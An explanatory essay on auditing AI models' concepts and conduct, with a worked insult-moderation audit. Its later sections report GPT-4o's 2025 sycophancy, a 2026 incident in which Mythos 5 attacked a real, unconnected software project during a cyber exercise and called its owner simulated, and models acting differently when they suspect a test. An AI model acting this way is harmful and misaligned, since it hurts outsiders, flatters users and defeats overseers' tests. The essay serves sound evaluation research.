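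A developer could use this method to prepare a model once and then correct it through its prompt. The method worked less well for facts dated after the model's training data ended, because the model kept attributing them to the prompt. Recent changes in how people use words are among these facts, so the model might cite a note about a newly offensive term as a rule instead of using it as part of its concept of the word. The study also tested isolated facts, while a corrected category has to work in many more situations.

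### What different kinds of access allow

Members of the public can test whether a model defines a category correctly, sorts cases into it and acts on it. Disagreement among the three is often the most useful result. If a model defines an insult as any remark that belittles someone but labels a belittling remark harmless, it isn't sorting by its own definition.

Outsiders can also vary the wording and language of a case. The dialect tests and the triplet maps need little more than this kind of access. Translated cases need raters who speak the language, because a literal translation can remove an insult or add one. Some services provide the probabilities behind an answer. A model that gives "harmless" a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% may write the same word, but the first is close to changing its answer.

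| Access | What it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Definitions, sorting and conduct across wordings and languages | Different internal causes of the same answer |
| Full written reasoning | The considerations a model writes down before acting | Influences that the reasoning leaves out |
| Open weights | Probes, sparse autoencoders, steering and swapped activations | Whether the model uses those states in ordinary work |
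| The developer's records | Earlier versions, the base model and the feedback data | Whether the raters' standard suits the model's users |

Anyone with the weights can train a probe, but the probe may detect something the model doesn't use. In forum comments, rude words and contempt usually occur together, so a probe for insults could score well by detecting only the rude words. The model's replies might depend on the contempt or on neither. To check, a researcher can remove the direction the probe detects and see whether the model's replies change. If they don't, the model probably doesn't need that direction for those replies, though it may hold the same information elsewhere.

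Features found by sparse autoencoders are similarly hard to name. If the 50 texts that most activate a feature are all insults full of swearing, "insult" and "swearing" describe it equally well. To choose between them, the researcher also has to check whether the feature activates on polite contempt and on friendly swearing.

Steering tests causation directly, but it can push activations to values that no text produces. Suppose real comments score between −3 and 8 along a model's insult direction (these numbers are invented), and a researcher adds 40. If the model then writes abuse, that only shows how it behaves at such extreme values. Raising the score from 1 to 6 would give better evidence, especially if pushes of the same size in random directions had no such effect.

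Even a score of 6 can be unnatural if the rest of the activations come from a thank-you note. Swapping in the activations from a real insult avoids inventing a vector, but the resulting mixture may still never occur with any text. Steering evidence is therefore most convincing when several kinds of intervention agree and the predicted change also appears in response to ordinary text.

### A worked audit

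Suppose a forum owner wants to know whether a deployed model has the right concept of an insult. The numbers in this example are invented.

The owner first has to decide whose judgement counts. She recruits nine forum members, including people from groups that often receive abuse, and takes the majority's view as the standard. Before seeing any results, she also decides that to pass, the model must agree with the panel on at least 90% of the comments of each kind.

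She then draws 1,000 comments at random from the forum. The panel labels 60 of them as insults and 940 as harmless, and the model sorts the same comments without seeing the labels.

| Kind of comment | Number | Model agrees with panel | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open abuse | 35 | 33 | 94% |
| Plainly harmless | 925 | 907 | 98% |
| Condescending, with no rude words | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| Friendly teasing, with rude words | 15 | 5 | 33% |
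| All comments | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The total of 95% looks good, but a program that labelled every comment harmless would score 94%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with $p_e$, the agreement expected if the model used each label as often as it did but at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The model labelled 66 comments as insults: 33 cases of open abuse, 18 plainly harmless comments, 5 condescending ones and 10 teasing ones. So $p_e = 0.066 \times 0.060 + 0.934 \times 0.940 \approx 0.882$, and $\kappa \approx 0.58$. The program that always answers "harmless" would get a kappa of 0. A kappa of 0.58 suggests a problem, and the breakdown by kind of comment shows that the model fails on 30 of the 40 boundary cases, which are so rare that they hardly affect the total.

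With only 25 condescending comments, the true rate at which the model catches them could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 39%. So the owner collects 100 more condescending comments and 100 more teasing ones, all unpublished so that the developer can't have trained the model on them. The model labels 22 of the condescending comments as insults and passes 34 of the teasing ones, so it agrees with the panel on 28% of the 200 comments. Individual panel members agree with the rest of the panel on 87% of the same comments, so disputed cases don't fully explain the model's low score.

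Next, she asks in five different ways whether the condescending comments are insults, and the model answers yes for between 18 and 26 out of 100. When she asks whether the person addressed would feel belittled, it answers yes for 85. It answers yes for only 9 of 100 sincere versions, in which the same words fit the situation. For example, "Well done, you managed it all by yourself" can be kind to a child who has tied her shoelaces but rude to an engineer who has sent an email. The model can distinguish these cases, but it doesn't treat the difference as relevant to whether a comment is an insult.

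She then tests the model's conduct by asking it to write 200 replies to users who have made elementary mistakes. The panel reads these mixed with 200 replies by human moderators, without knowing who wrote which. It finds no open abuse in either set, but finds condescension in 46 of the model's replies and 16 of the moderators'.

If the weights are public, she can hire a researcher to examine the model's activations. Suppose a probe trained on half of the condescending comments and their sincere versions sorts 92% of the other half correctly. The researcher then replaces the activations from each sincere comment with those from its condescending version. The share of comments that the model classifies as belittling rises from 9% to 71%, but the share it labels as insults rises only from 3% to 7%. This suggests that the model uses the information to decide whether a comment is belittling, but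 hardly uses it to decide whether the comment is an insult.

The model passes on open abuse and harmless comments but fails on condescension and teasing. It seems to sort insults by rude vocabulary, although it has most of what it would need to apply the panel's category. The owner shouldn't use it to moderate condescension by asking it about insults. She could instead ask whether a comment belittles someone, after checking that this question also works for open abuse and teasing.

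This audit measures concept fit, but it can't show whether feedback improved or worsened it. To find out, she would need to run the same comments through the base model, with examples in the prompt so that it answers in the right form. If the base model also caught about 22 of the 100 condescending comments, training had probably left the category's boundary unchanged. If it caught 60, training had probably narrowed the category or weakened its effect on the answers. The belief-depth tests would also show whether the model keeps its judgements when someone argues against them.

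### Flattery that the tests missed

Different people designed the tests and the training signal in that audit. In April 2025, OpenAI trained and tested a model on overlapping signals, and a serious fault got through testing.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also concluded that the user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

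The tests before release mostly looked good. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, judging partly by the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used to train it. If people reward flattery when they rate responses for training, they will also reward it in testing. OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the user results were positive.

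On the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, which it says reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first fix changed the model's context and the second replaced its weights, so neither trained the flattering model to stop flattering.

Training on approval may have taught the model a different concept of help, in which a helpful answer is one that pleases the user. New instructions quickly improved the model's answers, which suggests that it could still write less flattering ones, as we would expect if training had mainly changed its defaults. But OpenAI didn't publish the size of the improvement or report testing whether the model could recognise flattery when asked. The episode shows that training on approval can push a model's behaviour away from what its developer intended, but we can't tell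 from it what happened to the model's concept of help.

### Judging an act harmful and doing it anyway

A later incident is better evidence, because researchers both questioned the model and observed its behaviour in the same situation. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it attacked a software project whose owner had nothing to do with the exercise, and described the owner as a simulated character.

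The institute's researchers replayed this run in a simulation with no internet connection (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They started from the model's own summary of its earlier work, which models often write during long tasks. They removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the owner was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real.

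For each version of the summary, the researchers let the model carry on with its task and separately asked it about the situation. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be out of scope and harm a real person, and it gave this answer more often as clarifications were added. Yet it continued the attack just as often, including in all 25 runs with all 16 clarifications.

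Adding an explicit instruction not to attack cut this from all 25 runs to 3. Järviniemi and colleagues find those three runs concerning. Still, the instruction changed the model's behavior far more than the facts justifying it did, although those facts were enough to change the model's answers.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said when asked that attacking would harm a real person. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the owner was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and conduct. An auditor who used a single question could therefore find a large gap or almost none.

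The separate question shows only how Mythos 5 classified the act when asked. During the task, the model may have had the right concept of harm and ignored it, or it may not have classified the act at all. Across models, between 11% and 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real harm.

The model's judgement also shifted as it worked. Järviniemi and colleagues took the runs with all 16 clarifications and asked the model about the owner after each step. The further it had got with the task, the more often it answered that the owner was simulated, though it had found no good evidence for this. The model therefore classified the same person differently depending on what it had been doing, although its weights hadn't changed. A probe for harm, read at each step, might show whether the earlier judgement was still present in the activations. Järviniemi and colleagues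 relied on written reasoning and answers, so their results can't settle this.

They suggest that the model used motivated reasoning, favouring conclusions that let it finish the task. They list 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the owner was real. One was that the owner must be an AI agent because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. All the invalid arguments supported the claim that the owner was simulated, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable models from the same company.

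This evidence is a little weaker than it looks because the owner was real. A poor argument is easier to overlook when its conclusion is true, so the researchers may have missed some poor arguments that the owner was real. The drift during the task is harder to explain by such oversights, and it supports their interpretation.

As in the reward hacking experiments, training seems to have affected a model's behavior less in long tasks than in conversation. Järviniemi and colleagues also suggest this, but they had no access to the training data, so their experiment can show a gap in the finished model but not which stage of training produced it.

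### Restraint for different reasons

The researchers also built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and measured how often eight models attacked someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 carried an attack through to the last stage in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in at most 1% of runs.

Models can have a low attack rate for different reasons. Counting attacks alone would have made GPT-5.5 look slightly safer than Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.5 never reached the last stage, but its written reasons for stopping were mostly practical, such as finding no way to proceed. Opus 5 usually stopped because the attack would be harmful or outside the exercise. If the practical obstacles disappeared, GPT-5.5 might well attack more often, but there is less reason to expect this of Opus 5.

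On the forum, too, a model might leave out an insult because the comment box has a length limit or because a filter rejected its first draft. The tester has to remove these obstacles before treating a low rate of insults as evidence that the concept guides the model's behavior.

### When a model suspects a test

Another possible reason for restraint is that the model has detected the test. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often detected tests, and newer models do so even more often.

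The suspicion can bias the results in either direction. If a model infers that its surroundings are simulated, it may do things that it wouldn't do to real people, and the test will overstate how badly it behaves. A model may instead infer that its values are being tested and behave unusually well, in which case the test will understate the problem.

In the institute's exercises, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its rate of 32% is hard to interpret. Mythos 5 mentioned that its values might be being tested in only 2% of runs, but identified that purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Later Claude models attacked much less and suspected such a test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement came from better values and how much from recognising the test.

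A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of tests, misbehaves at a rate $r_1$ in those and at a rate $r_0$ in the rest. The tester observes

$$r = a\,r_1 + (1-a)\,r_0$$

As an invented example, a model might misbehave in 2% of tests overall, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40% of the tests, its rate in the others is 0.02 / 0.6, or about 3.3%. If it recognises 95%, the rate is 0.02 / 0.05, or 40%. Applying these rates to real use assumes that the unrecognised tests are typical of it, but they may just be the ones with the least obvious temptation to misbehave.

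To use the formula, a tester needs to know how often a model recognises tests and how that changes its behaviour. A model's written reasoning only partly shows how often it recognises tests, since it may recognise one without writing that down. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic therefore had an investigator with interpretability tools review the transcripts of its automated audit. The investigator linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

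These figures come from cheema's (2026) summary of the model's system card in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The post criticises the card for offering little or no estimate of whether evaluation awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because without that estimate readers can tell that the audit results are less reliable but can't correct them.

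Developers have become more cautious about their own results. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it to add that finding no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. Anthropic, in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents.

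Awareness of testing also affects how a model answers questions about concepts. "Is this remark an insult?" is obviously a test question, and a model may answer it more carefully than it would sort the same remark in a queue of 500 comments. An auditor can place the cases inside an ordinary task and compare the labels with those from direct questions. In the forum audit, the auditor would mix the 100 condescending comments into a normal day's queue.

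Telling a model that a situation is real may not stop it from suspecting a test. The researchers who trained models to accept facts in the prompt also tried using such facts to change whether the models thought they were in a test. In early experiments on small models, this worked no better than putting the same text in an ordinary prompt or editing the scenario.

Records of real use avoid much of this problem, because most of the people in them aren't testing anything. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often a model still suspected a simulation during real work inside the company. Records also contain few of the boundary cases an audit needs, and the people in them have a right to privacy. A developer could search the records automatically for condescending replies and have raters judge only those, with names removed. It could then check whether the model writes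 such replies as often in tests as in real conversations.
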